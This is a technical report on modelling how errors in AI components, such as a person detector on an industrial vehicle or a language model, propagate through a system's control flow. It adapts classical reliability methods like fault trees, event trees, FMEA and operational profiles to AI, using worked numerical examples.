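# Modelling how AI errors propagate through a system's control flow

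## What risk propagation means when an AI component steers a system

Risk propagation is the passage of an error from the part of a system where it arises, through later steps, to the point where the system absorbs it, alters it or does harm. Engineers have modelled it for decades in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, where the faulty part is usually a pump, a valve or a person. This report covers errors that arise in an AI component, which is a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images or a language model that drafts work orders. An AI component causes harm through the larger system it belongs to. For example, a person detector can contribute to a collision only if its output affects how a vehicle moves.

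*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), a paper on AI in multi-stage processes such as logistics, points out that most evaluation techniques cover only isolated model performance, such as classification accuracy, while the effects on other parts of the system remain poorly understood or underestimated. Accuracy is the share of test cases that a component gets right, but the risk also depends on what a braking controller, a dispatcher or a nurse does with the wrong outputs.

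### From a wrong output to harm

Control flow is the order of steps, branches and feedback loops by which a system decides and acts. A component is in the control flow when its output determines, or helps determine, what the system does next. *Painting the AI Risk Picture*, by DNV (a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment), argues that sources of AI risk such as biased data or poor accuracy cause harm only through the system around them. Its main example is a ship on which AI may do anything from tracking other objects at sea to keeping the ship on a route.

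Suppose that the vision component on such a ship fails to register a small fishing boat against the glare. If the component only writes a log, the error leaves a gap in the file but doesn't change the ship's course. However, if the owner later uses the log to decide which waters need a second lookout, the log becomes part of the control flow, with a delay of some months. If the component advises the officer on watch, the boat is missing from the display and the outcome depends on whether the officer looks out of the window. DNV adds that poor explainability can make the human check less effective, so the officer's chance of catching the error also depends partly on the component. If the component steers, the error directly affects the ship's course unless the builders have added a barrier, a separate safeguard that stops an error from causing harm or limits the harm.

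The same AI error, occurring equally often, can carry very different risks. Regulators have begun to take this into account. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, a joint paper by the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators covers how to manage systems based on the consequences of an AI failure and the AI's level of autonomy.

People often mix up harm and hazard in everyday speech. Harm is the injury, damage or loss itself. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if the surrounding conditions are unfavourable. For example, the ship is in a hazardous state when its course crosses the fishing boat's, and whether they collide depends on whether the boat's crew notice and move. *AI risk* (2024), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, makes a related distinction, using terms from disaster research to divide risk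 into hazard, exposure (roughly, who or what is in the way) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer).

The glare is a hazardous circumstance, meaning a condition in the surroundings that makes an AI error more likely or more harmful. Designers usually state the conditions in which their system is meant to work, called the operational design domain. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* proposes extending this idea from automated driving to AI systems in general, so that assessors can judge hazards and harms against a stated set of conditions. If glare lies inside the domain, the risk assessment has to cover it.

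### How a component failure reaches an outcome

In probabilistic risk assessment, the classical way to calculate the risk of an accident, analysts break the accident into events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the method in nuclear regulation, traces the idea to a 1953 memorandum from the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which ran reactors for the US weapons programme. He proposed examining separately each link in the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that ends in a disaster, then combining the results. Eight months later the company had concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to think of every way a reactor might fail, and the statisticians knew little about reactors while the engineers knew little about statistics.

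The first full-scope assessment came two decades later with the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team examined two plants in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors of the type had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the team could not have got this number by counting accidents. They calculated it from the failures of parts, using two kinds of diagram.

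A fault tree works back from the accident. It starts with an unwanted event and branches down into the combinations of failures that could produce it. One of the NRC study's own small examples is the loss of electric power to a plant's emergency safety systems. Alternating current supplies the energy, and direct current runs the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either one is enough, so an OR gate joins them. With a probability of 0.001 for each:

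P(power lost) ≈ 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

The plain sum counts twice the case in which both fail. If the two are independent, the exact value is 0.001999, so the difference is negligible. One level down, alternating current has two sources, the grid outside and the diesel generators on site. Both must fail before the current is lost, so an AND gate joins them, and if they fail independently, their probabilities multiply. The analysts continue down the tree until they reach failures for which records exist. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* requires each event to specify the piece of equipment and its failure mode, the way in which it fails, as in "valve stuck open" rather than "valve fails."

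An event tree works forward from the first failure. In the NRC study's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and what follows depends on four systems in turn: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and the containment building. If each system either works or fails, there are 2⁴ = 16 sequences. But nothing else runs without power, so the eight sequences that begin with a loss of power reduce to one. A tree with only power and cooling has three paths. F is the number of such pipe breaks per year.

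| After the pipe breaks | Frequency per year | Reactor core |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | F × (1 − P_power) × (1 − P_cooling) ≈ F | Stays intact |
| Power works, cooling fails | F × (1 − P_power) × P_cooling ≈ F × P_cooling | Melts |
| Power fails, so cooling cannot run | F × P_power | Melts |

The fault tree supplies the 0.002 for P_power. If F were one in 10,000 (an illustrative round number), the last path would have a frequency of two in ten million per year. The effect of a dead battery in the direct-current supply thus propagates up through an OR gate and along one path of the event tree to a melted core.

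The branches allow only success or failure. The study's team counted a system's partial success as failure wherever they could not calculate its effects with reasonable certainty, which errs on the safe side for a cooling system. It is less clear how to classify the result when an AI component detects a person but places him two metres to the left of his actual position.

### What the calculation takes for granted

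The arithmetic is easy, and it gives a sound answer if three assumptions hold at least roughly: analysts can list the failure modes, failure rates are stable, and analysts know how failures depend on one another.

The list of paths comes first because a path missing from it adds nothing to the total. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the same order for a functional safety assessment, with hazard analysis before likelihoods. The NRC study's team acknowledged that they could not prove their list complete, but they thought a significant omission unlikely. They seem to have been right. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, who had sat on a panel that reviewed the study, thought forty years later that it had missed no important accident sequences. However, a reactor consists mostly of parts that can do only a few things. Jackson, Raman and colleagues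 (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that the classical method suits well-characterised components but, without significant adaptation, is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended environments. They also describe a version of it for general-purpose AI, which is discussed in a later section.

Stable failure rates matter because the records nearly always come from other systems. A few hundred reactor-years gave too little data on most components, so the NRC team borrowed rates from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. Most of these rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team accounted for this by giving each rate a spread of possible values and using repeated random sampling to carry the spread through to the result. But the borrowed rates were useful only if a valve in a reactor failed about as often as a similar valve in similar service elsewhere.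 Where an accident would expose parts to radiation and hot steam, specialists raised the rates. A failure rate is therefore stable only within stated conditions, and someone has to know which conditions affect it.

Dependence can do the most damage to the answer. The general rule, as Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives it, is

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

Multiplying the probabilities of A and B gives the probability of both only when A and B are independent. In the AND gate example, with made-up values, the grid fails with probability 0.02 and the diesel generators fail with probability 0.05. If the two failures are independent, the plant loses its alternating current with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. But if the floods that bring down the grid also tend to disable the diesels, so that the diesels fail in half of the cases in which the grid is down, the probability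 is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times as high.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of several components from one shared cause. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. He also reports that in the 1960s a contractor for the NRC's predecessor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The agency recognised the figures as impossibly optimistic and attributed the large error to uncertainty about common causes. The 1975 team tried hard to account for common causes but still called them the most uncertain area of their work.

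A review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis endorsed the study's methods in 1978 but, by Budnitz's account in Bartel, found that the team had considerably underestimated their uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had found to be much more important than people had thought. The method remained in use, and it works well for the kind of machine engineers designed it for. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out how to construct fault trees for wider use.

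### A vehicle that brakes for people

One small example will serve throughout to show what changes with an AI component. All its numbers are invented.

A vehicle carries goods around an industrial site. It has a camera and an AI person detector, and as it nears a person the detector gets three camera frames. The vehicle brakes at the first detection. How often the detector misses a person depends on the light:

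| Light | Share of encounters | Frames in which the detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10% |
| Low sun | 2% | 60% |

An encounter is one approach to one person, during which the light stays the same. Within one kind of light, misses in successive frames are independent, so a miss in the first frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the second.

The detector is the AI component, and it is in the control flow because its output determines whether the vehicle brakes. The hazard is that the vehicle keeps driving towards a person. The harm is the collision, which the person may still avoid by stepping aside. Low sun is the hazardous circumstance. The example leaves out a good deal, including false alarms, but it is enough to cast doubt on each of the three assumptions.

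A large input-output space breaks the assumption that analysts can list the failure modes. The input-output space is the set of all inputs a component can receive and all outputs it can give. A valve has a handful of positions, whereas the detector may receive any image that the camera can produce. The failure mode "misses a person" covers too many cases for an engineer to write down, since they vary with the person, the pose and the pallets in the way. Our example includes low sun, but on a real site somebody would have to think of it. Language models add a difficulty on the output side because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they can fail in ways that mask the error.

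Stochastic performance breaks the assumption of stable rates. Performance is stochastic when only probabilities can describe it, because the inputs vary, the component samples its outputs at random, or both. The detector has a different miss rate for each kind of light, so its overall rate depends on how often each kind occurs. If the vehicle moves to a yard that faces the evening sun, the overall rate goes up even though the software hasn't changed. The reactor engineers could correct a valve's failure rate for hot steam because they knew to correct for steam.

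Rare circumstances break the assumption that analysts know how failures depend on each other. All three frames of an encounter share the same light, so to an analyst who does not know what the light was, a miss in the first frame is evidence of low sun and therefore a reason to expect a miss in the second. Low sun is a shared cause of failure, as the flood was for the grid and the diesels, but an engineer could look up the flood in local records. Low sun is so rare that a site trial of ordinary length may contain hardly any encounters with it, and in the other encounters the frames fail independently.

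## Why a large input-output space prevents a list of failure modes

An analyst can list the failure modes of a valve, but doing the same for the site vehicle's person detector would mean covering every image the detector might get wrong and every wrong answer it might give.

### Counting inputs and outputs

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is about the size of an icon on a screen. It has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey, so the number of different images is

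256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

An image of only 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible variants. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years to test them all.

Almost all of these images look like static, and no camera on an industrial site will ever produce them. But there are still too many realistic scenes to test. Suppose ten features of a scene matter, such as the person's distance, pose and clothing, the light, and the pallets in the way, and each has ten settings. That makes 10¹⁰ scenes, which would take over 300 years to test at one per second. The testers would also have to know which ten features matter.

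There are also many possible outputs. If the detector marks the person with a rectangle, there are 164,836 possible rectangles in the small image. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts.

### Why a few tests are enough for ordinary software

Engineers trust a program that adds two 64-bit numbers after a handful of tests, even though it has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so size alone isn't the problem. One way they reduce the number of tests is equivalence partitioning, which *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) describes as grouping similar inputs into classes that cover contiguous regions of the input space. The tester then tries one or two inputs from each class. Boundary-value analysis adds tests on either side of the border between classes, where programmers often make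 mistakes.

Suppose a conventional program cuts the vehicle's motor above 10 km/h. Its inputs fall into two classes, speeds up to 10 km/h and speeds above it, and a tester might try 0, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and the top speed. The tester doesn't need to test 6 km/h and 7 km/h separately, because the code makes a single comparison and treats both alike. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a loop, which should work for any number of repetitions if it works for zero, one and the maximum.

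Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, gives two conditions for this inference. Testers must be able to identify the boundaries, and behaviour between them must be predictable. A learned model may meet neither condition. The detector's output comes from a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusted together, not from a line of code for "person in a dark coat", so the border between "person" and "no person" can run almost anywhere. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes image classifiers that give inconsistent results after pixel changes too small for people to see. Adelard adds that defects also occur far from the expected edge cases. Two correct answers on similar images are therefore weak evidence about a third image between them.

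Researchers have looked for other ways to form classes of inputs. *DeepTest* (2017), an early method for testing networks that steer cars, grouped images by neuron coverage, roughly the set of artificial neurons that an image activates. It assumed that a network behaves similarly on images with similar coverage. This gives testers a systematic way to explore the input space, but if the assumption fails for a group, passing a test on one image is little evidence that the network will pass on the others.

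### No document states the right output

The early forms of partition and boundary testing also require a specification, a statement of what the program should do, according to *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022). For most AI components, nobody has a complete one. Adelard explains that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably write ordinary software to produce it. Instead, they describe the task in general terms, such as identifying humans in an image, and collect examples. The training data then serves as the specification.

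On the industrial site, the general description leaves open, for example, whether the detector should report a driver in the cab of a parked lorry, a life-size figure on a safety poster, or a glove visible above a stack of pallets. The people who label the training images will settle some such cases, perhaps inconsistently, and will never see others.

A large input-output space makes "failure" itself hard to define. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), the Trail of Bits paper that proposed operational design domains for AI in general, takes its definition from an international standard. A failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. If nobody has specified how the system should respond to a glove above a pallet, nobody can say whether ignoring one is a failure.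 A component can also meet its stated requirements and still do something its designers didn't want.

### One error with several outcomes

Failures of the whole vehicle, such as hitting someone, are much easier to agree on. But the same detector output can lead to a safe stop or a collision, depending on the vehicle's state.

In this example, with invented distances, the camera takes its three frames when the person is 8, 6 and 4 metres ahead, and the person doesn't move. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, ignoring the delay before the brakes act. In one possible case, the detector misses the person in the first two frames and finds him in the third, at 4 metres.

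| State of the vehicle | Stopping distance | Outcome of a first detection at 4 m | Chance of not stopping in time, ordinary light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, empty, slows at 2 m/s² | 2.25 m | Stops 1.75 m short of him | 0.1³ = 0.001 |
| 3 m/s, loaded, slows at 1 m/s² | 4.5 m | Hits him at 1 m/s | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 5 m/s, empty, slows at 2 m/s² | 6.25 m | Hits him at 3 m/s | 0.1 |

The last column covers all encounters in ordinary light, where the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. The slow, empty vehicle can stop in time after a detection in any of the three frames, the loaded one only after a detection in either of the first two, and the fast one only after a detection in the first. The detector is equally good in all three rows, but the fast vehicle is 100 times more likely than the slow, empty one to fail to stop in time. No camera image shows how heavy the load is, so someone who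 studies only the detector can't tell the rows apart.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, concluded that learned components have distinctive faults but no distinctive failure modes, since most software failures are an incorrect output for a given input. That is true, and it supports the argument that these problems are not specific to AI. It also gives a complete list of failure modes with one entry, "wrong output." But an event tree needs a probability and a consequence for each entry, and a wrong output can lead to either a safe stop or a collision. The difficulty is finding a list that is both complete and detailed enough to be useful.

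### What a risk priority number combines

Engineers often record failure modes in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a machine part by part, or a process step by step, and writes down how each could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each entry from 1 to 10 for occurrence (how often it happens), severity (how bad it is) and lack of detectability (how likely it is to go unnoticed). The product is the risk priority number:

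RPN = O × S × D

It lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, carried out a simplified FMEA for a hospital. Their example is a PET/CT scan, which shows both metabolic activity and anatomy. An AI system marks possible tumours in the scan, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. Four of the entries concern wrong AI output:

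| Step | Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Interpretation | Faulty data interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

"Non-robust model" scores highest in the analysis. Mercolli and colleagues reasoned that a clinic without details about a model has to assume it is unreliable. They set severity at 8 because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and detectability at 10 because the error could pass unnoticed. They kept occurrence at 3 by assuming that nobody attacks the system and that the data are of the kind the model was designed for. The 3 therefore holds only within an operational design domain that isn't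 stated in the row.

The row also has only one severity score and one detectability score for all of the model's errors, even though the errors differ in both respects. If the model misses one of a patient's thirty tumours, the treatment may well stay the same, but if it misses the only tumour, the patient may go home untreated. A physician might spot a mark on a healthy bladder at once but overlook a missing mark on a small lymph node.

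How much this matters depends on how the team divides errors into rows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a model's errors are trivial and obvious (S = 2, D = 2), while 5% are catastrophic and nearly invisible (S = 10, D = 10), and that O = 3 for all errors together. Scoring the average error gives 3 × 2.4 × 2.4 ≈ 17, while scoring the worst one gives 3 × 10 × 10 = 300. If the team splits the row and gives the rarer errors O = 1, it gets 12 for the trivial errors and 100 for the catastrophic ones. The same model can therefore receive a different priority depending on how the team scores it. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA to image generators, similarly notes that results can differ drastically depending on how much of the development process the team decides to analyse.

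The product of the scores isn't proportional to the expected harm. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, O = 1 means that a failure happens in less than 0.01% of cases and O = 10 that it happens in more than 5%, so the frequency rises at least 500-fold while the score rises tenfold. The detectability scale is also uncertain. In the published paper, D = 10 means that staff detect at most 20% of the failures. In its preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), D = 10 means that the probability of a failure going undetected is above 0.2. A failure that staff catch half the time would get a 10 on the preprint's scale but not on the published one.

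The table's rows aren't consistent with each other in the way that the events in an event tree are. Faulty AI output can't mislead physicians more often than the AI system produces it, yet its occurrence score is 6 in the interpretation step and at most 3 for any of the model failures that produce it. This is forgivable in a simplified teaching example. Mercolli and colleagues call the risk priority number (RPN) uncertain and ask whether it is meaningful to multiply the severity, occurrence and detection scores at all. They supplement the RPN with a fault tree, in which an AND gate joins a wrong AI output to the physicians' failure to notice it. If better checks by physicians lowered the detection score from 10 to 2, the RPN would drop from 240 to 48, although the model would make the same mistakes.

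Khlaaf also argues that FMEA suits hardware, whose parts have clear functions and measured rates of random failure, whereas software fails systematically because of its design. This objection applies only partly to the medical example, because its rows are steps in a clinical process rather than parts of a model. I think the example is a reasonable way to decide where a clinic should put its checks. But an analyst can't put the 240 into a risk calculation, because it is a priority score rather than a probability.

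### A grid fault detector with two answers

A list of failure modes is easier to keep short if the component can give only a few answers. Schnitzer and colleagues studied a neural network that analyses voltage and current over time to detect high-impedance ground faults in a power grid. In such a fault, current leaks to earth through a poor conductor. The leak can start a wildfire, and even specialists find it hard to recognise. The team assumed "for simplicity" that the network gives one of two answers, fault or no fault. If it reports a fault, an alarm goes to a human who decides what to do.

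A component with only two possible answers can be wrong in only two ways, by missing a fault or raising a false alarm. Adelard agrees that limited outputs can give some confidence that a list of failure modes is complete, but warns that it is still hard to know when the component will fail, because its output is often an erratic function of its input.

The simplification also removes distinctions that affect the harm. An alarm ten minutes late counts as correct or as a miss, depending on the cutoff the analyst chooses. A missed fault over wet ground is in the same class as one over dry grass in a high wind, which is more likely to start a fire. A false alarm may take up a few minutes of an engineer's time, or it may lead the operator to shut down part of the grid.

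To address the input side, Schnitzer and colleagues compiled a list of 24 "AI hazards," meaning root causes such as poor robustness, unreliability in unusual cases and an inadequately specified operational design domain. For robustness, they propose disturbing the input data, measuring the network's loss of performance and comparing it with a maximum tolerable loss. The result is an average over only the disturbances that someone thought to simulate. Evidence that the framework works is also limited, because the team simulated its use in four hours of interviews with the lead data scientist and a domain expert, and demonstrated only four of the 24 hazards.

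### Lists built from observed failures

Since 2025, researchers have produced many lists of failure modes for language models and the systems around them. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) names fifteen, including drift over a long chain of reasoning and calls to the wrong software tool. Cemri and colleagues list fourteen for groups of cooperating models, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses their list as a baseline. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts the errors of 83 models into categories. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the FMEA format and links failure modes to causes, observable signals and controls.

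These lists give engineers a shared vocabulary, and a team that starts from one will probably overlook less, but the lists may not be complete. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates the errors researchers observe from the categories they sort them into, and points out that the categories depend on how fine a resolution the researchers choose. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which generates a list for each system from records of its runs, goes further and argues that there is no true list to discover. A valve, by contrast, does have a more or less true list of failure modes.

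A list drawn from observed failures also misses those that haven't happened yet. If one output in 10,000 fails in a particular way, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no example. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* relied on sampling because analysing every error would have taken too much computation. Cemri and colleagues found that a language model agreed closely with human experts when assigning failures to the fourteen modes on their list, which supports the labelling but doesn't show that the list is complete. Incident reports are a useful supplement because they start from real harm, but the analysis comes after the failure and without access to the system's components, a limitation that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports in its own method.

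Some failures leave hardly any trace to record. *FailureAtlas* (2026) catalogues failures in software that passes requests to language models from several providers. It reports that the most dangerous failures are mostly silent, with the server returning its normal success code alongside corrupted content. It also predicts that new failure modes will appear faster than any one team can document them, so the catalogue is open to outside contributions.

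### Shortening the list

One remedy is to group outputs by what the system does next rather than by what is wrong with them. For the vehicle, four groups cover every encounter and every false alarm: it brakes in time, brakes too late, doesn't brake, or brakes when nobody is there. A box two metres to the left of the person then doesn't need its own row. If the vehicle brakes anyway, the error is harmless, and if it steers into the apparent gap, the analyst has found a missing group. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) takes a similar approach to a pedestrian detector, using a table that connects classes of error to underlying weaknesses, causes and countermeasures.

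I find grouping by consequence the most useful of the remedies, because the groups can serve directly as branches of an event tree. But it requires a good model of everything after the detector. The boundary between "in time" and "too late" depends on speed and load, so an analyst who doesn't know about the loaded vehicle will put some collisions in the harmless group. Grouping also leaves unknown which images lead to which group. Free text is difficult to sort, because a maintenance instruction from a language model may read well but name the wrong valve, and it takes somebody who knows the plant to notice.

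Another remedy is to adapt the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from chemical engineering, in which a team takes each flow in a plant and asks what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or none. When these prompts, called guidewords, are applied to the detector's output, "none" suggests a missed person, "other" a person in the wrong place, and "late" a detection in the third frame. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have adapted HAZOP to the perception software of self-driving vehicles. For general-purpose AI, it proposes "deviation classes," which are general ways of going wrong rather than specific failure modes.

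Guidewords make a team consider deviations it might have skipped, whether it studies one component or a whole system. But the guideword "none" only prompts the team to ask about missed people, and doesn't point to low sun as a cause. Guidewords suited to AI faults are also at an early stage, and Adelard lists them as a subject for future research, along with a broad catalogue of AI "pathologies" such as hallucination (plausible but false content).

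The remaining approach is to restrict the operational design domain. If the vehicle parks whenever the sun is low, it avoids the 2% of encounters that have a 60% miss rate. Khlaaf applies the same logic to general-purpose models and asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the uses are too numerous to assess together. Engineers can also limit the outputs by design, which a later section covers.

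Restricting the vehicle's domain excludes bad conditions but still leaves too many possible inputs to list. A rule that excluded 99.9% of the small greyscale images would leave about 10¹⁸⁸⁵. The vehicle also has to recognise when it is leaving its domain. Adelard points out that specifying acceptable lighting for an object detector is much easier than determining from an image whether the lighting is acceptable. The vehicle could use a clock and a compass to detect that it is facing the evening sun, but not to detect sunlight reflecting off a wet windscreen at noon. Steimers and Schneider (2022) observe in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that people often cannot completely define the boundaries of the complex environments in which they use AI.

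If monitoring isn't feasible, Adelard suggests changing the surroundings, for example by installing lamps. At the extreme, an operator could allow only inputs on which the component has passed a test, but that would give up most of the benefit of a component that can handle new inputs. Even well-chosen limits on the operating environment don't specify how often each condition within them occurs. Adelard therefore wants the description of the environment to include the distribution of inputs too, since a learned model tends to do better on conditions that were common in its training data.

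## What an error rate means when AI performance is stochastic

An error rate is an average over the inputs a component receives. For the site vehicle's person detector, it combines a miss rate of 10% in ordinary light with one of 60% in low sun. The average doesn't show whether misses occur singly or in a row, although three misses in a row matter far more than three spread over an afternoon.

### Where the randomness comes from

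The detector in our example always gives the same output for the same image. Its misses look random only because nobody can predict the next image. A language model adds randomness of its own because it calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

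A test that asks each question once can't tell these two kinds of variation apart, although they call for different remedies. Suppose a language model gets 11% of questions wrong, and an engineer decides to ask every question three times and take the majority answer. If the model has an 11% chance of failing each time, whatever the question, at least two of the three answers are wrong in

3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ ≈ 3.4%

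of cases. If it always fails on the same 11% of questions, the majority is wrong in 11% of cases and the extra computation achieves nothing.

Engineers can switch off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token, but in practice some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City."

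The texts differed because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then develops differently. When the team used the same order for all batch sizes, the 1,000 texts were identical. This made processing slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

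The 80 texts came from one prompt to one model, and both birthplaces are correct, so the texts show variation in wording rather than an error rate. But the same kind of variation could make a component pass a test on a quiet server and fail on the same input when the server is busy, and an engineer who replays an accident may not see the error again. Making the arithmetic independent of server load makes errors repeatable, but it doesn't make them less frequent.

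Performance can also change over time. Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator mostly assumes a model that stops learning before deployment. If the model kept learning in use, Adelard argues, an assessor would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Even if the model doesn't learn in use, the supplier may update it, the camera lens may get dirty, or the site may add an evening shift. The old failure counts then come from a different system or different conditions.

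### Averaging over the operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and θ(x) is the probability that the component fails on x, then

P(failure) = Σ Op(x) × θ(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. For a component without random outputs, θ(x) is either 0 or 1. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give this version for image classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum. For the vehicle, we can group the images by light:

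0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.11

The detector misses a person in 11% of frames. In a yard with low sun in 20% of encounters, the same formula gives 20%.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases, weights each condition by its share of those cases. If half of the test frames showed people in low sun, the same detector would have a 35% miss rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced data like this because they want the model to do well on every category of input. But the resulting error rate applies to the site only if the site has the same mix of conditions, or if the detector does equally well in all of them.

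Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, provide an example with two older language models. They gave both models yes/no questions about short passages (the BoolQ benchmark) and multiple-choice questions from school reading tests (RACE-H). GPT-4o answered 91% of the first kind correctly but only 55% of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. Applying the formula to their unrounded scores gives these failure rates:

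| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

A customer who read only the first row would think the models were nearly equal. The 55% may be unreliable, because the paper's description of the RACE-H results ranks GPT-4o second of four models, while the table gives it the lowest score. The same arithmetic applies to any model with results this uneven.

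### Dividing the input space into cells

Nobody can measure θ(x) for every image. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: Op_i, the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λ_i, the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure probability is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

The calculation for the vehicle was a crude version with two cells.

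The analyst estimates Op_i from where the collected data lie, and λ_i by running the model on random points inside the cell and counting the errors. Counting errors requires knowing the right answer at each point. For this, Zhao and colleagues rely on an observation that images with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, the correct label for one image in a cell is correct for the whole cell.

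A demonstration of the method used points in a square that belonged to two classes, with the square divided into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the average to 0.49%, because many inputs were near the border between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

Both results are well below the 1.8% error rate on the test data. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell average as a sign that the model is robust, but the way they label cells that contain no data could also explain it. They label each of these cells by a majority vote of the model's own predictions, so a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as free of errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions. Their upper confidence bound of 0.4899% also looks too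 low, since their formula gives about 0.9% with the variance they report.

The number of cells is a bigger obstacle. With 250 divisions per pixel, the 784-pixel image from the previous section would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells. For two standard image collections, the team used another neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, then evaluated only the most heavily used cells. They suggest covering, for example, 99% of the operational profile and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This is cautious, but it adds a full percentage point to the failure rate, which may be more than the whole allowance for a safety component. Assuming an average failure rate for the rest instead may be wrong for the unusual inputs that matter, such as people in low sun.

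Dong, Huang and colleagues later made the method part of a larger assessment in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They start from a safety target for a whole vehicle and use HAZOP and fault trees to derive a requirement for the learned component. They then use an extended version of the cell method to argue that the component meets that requirement. Their case studies cover simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

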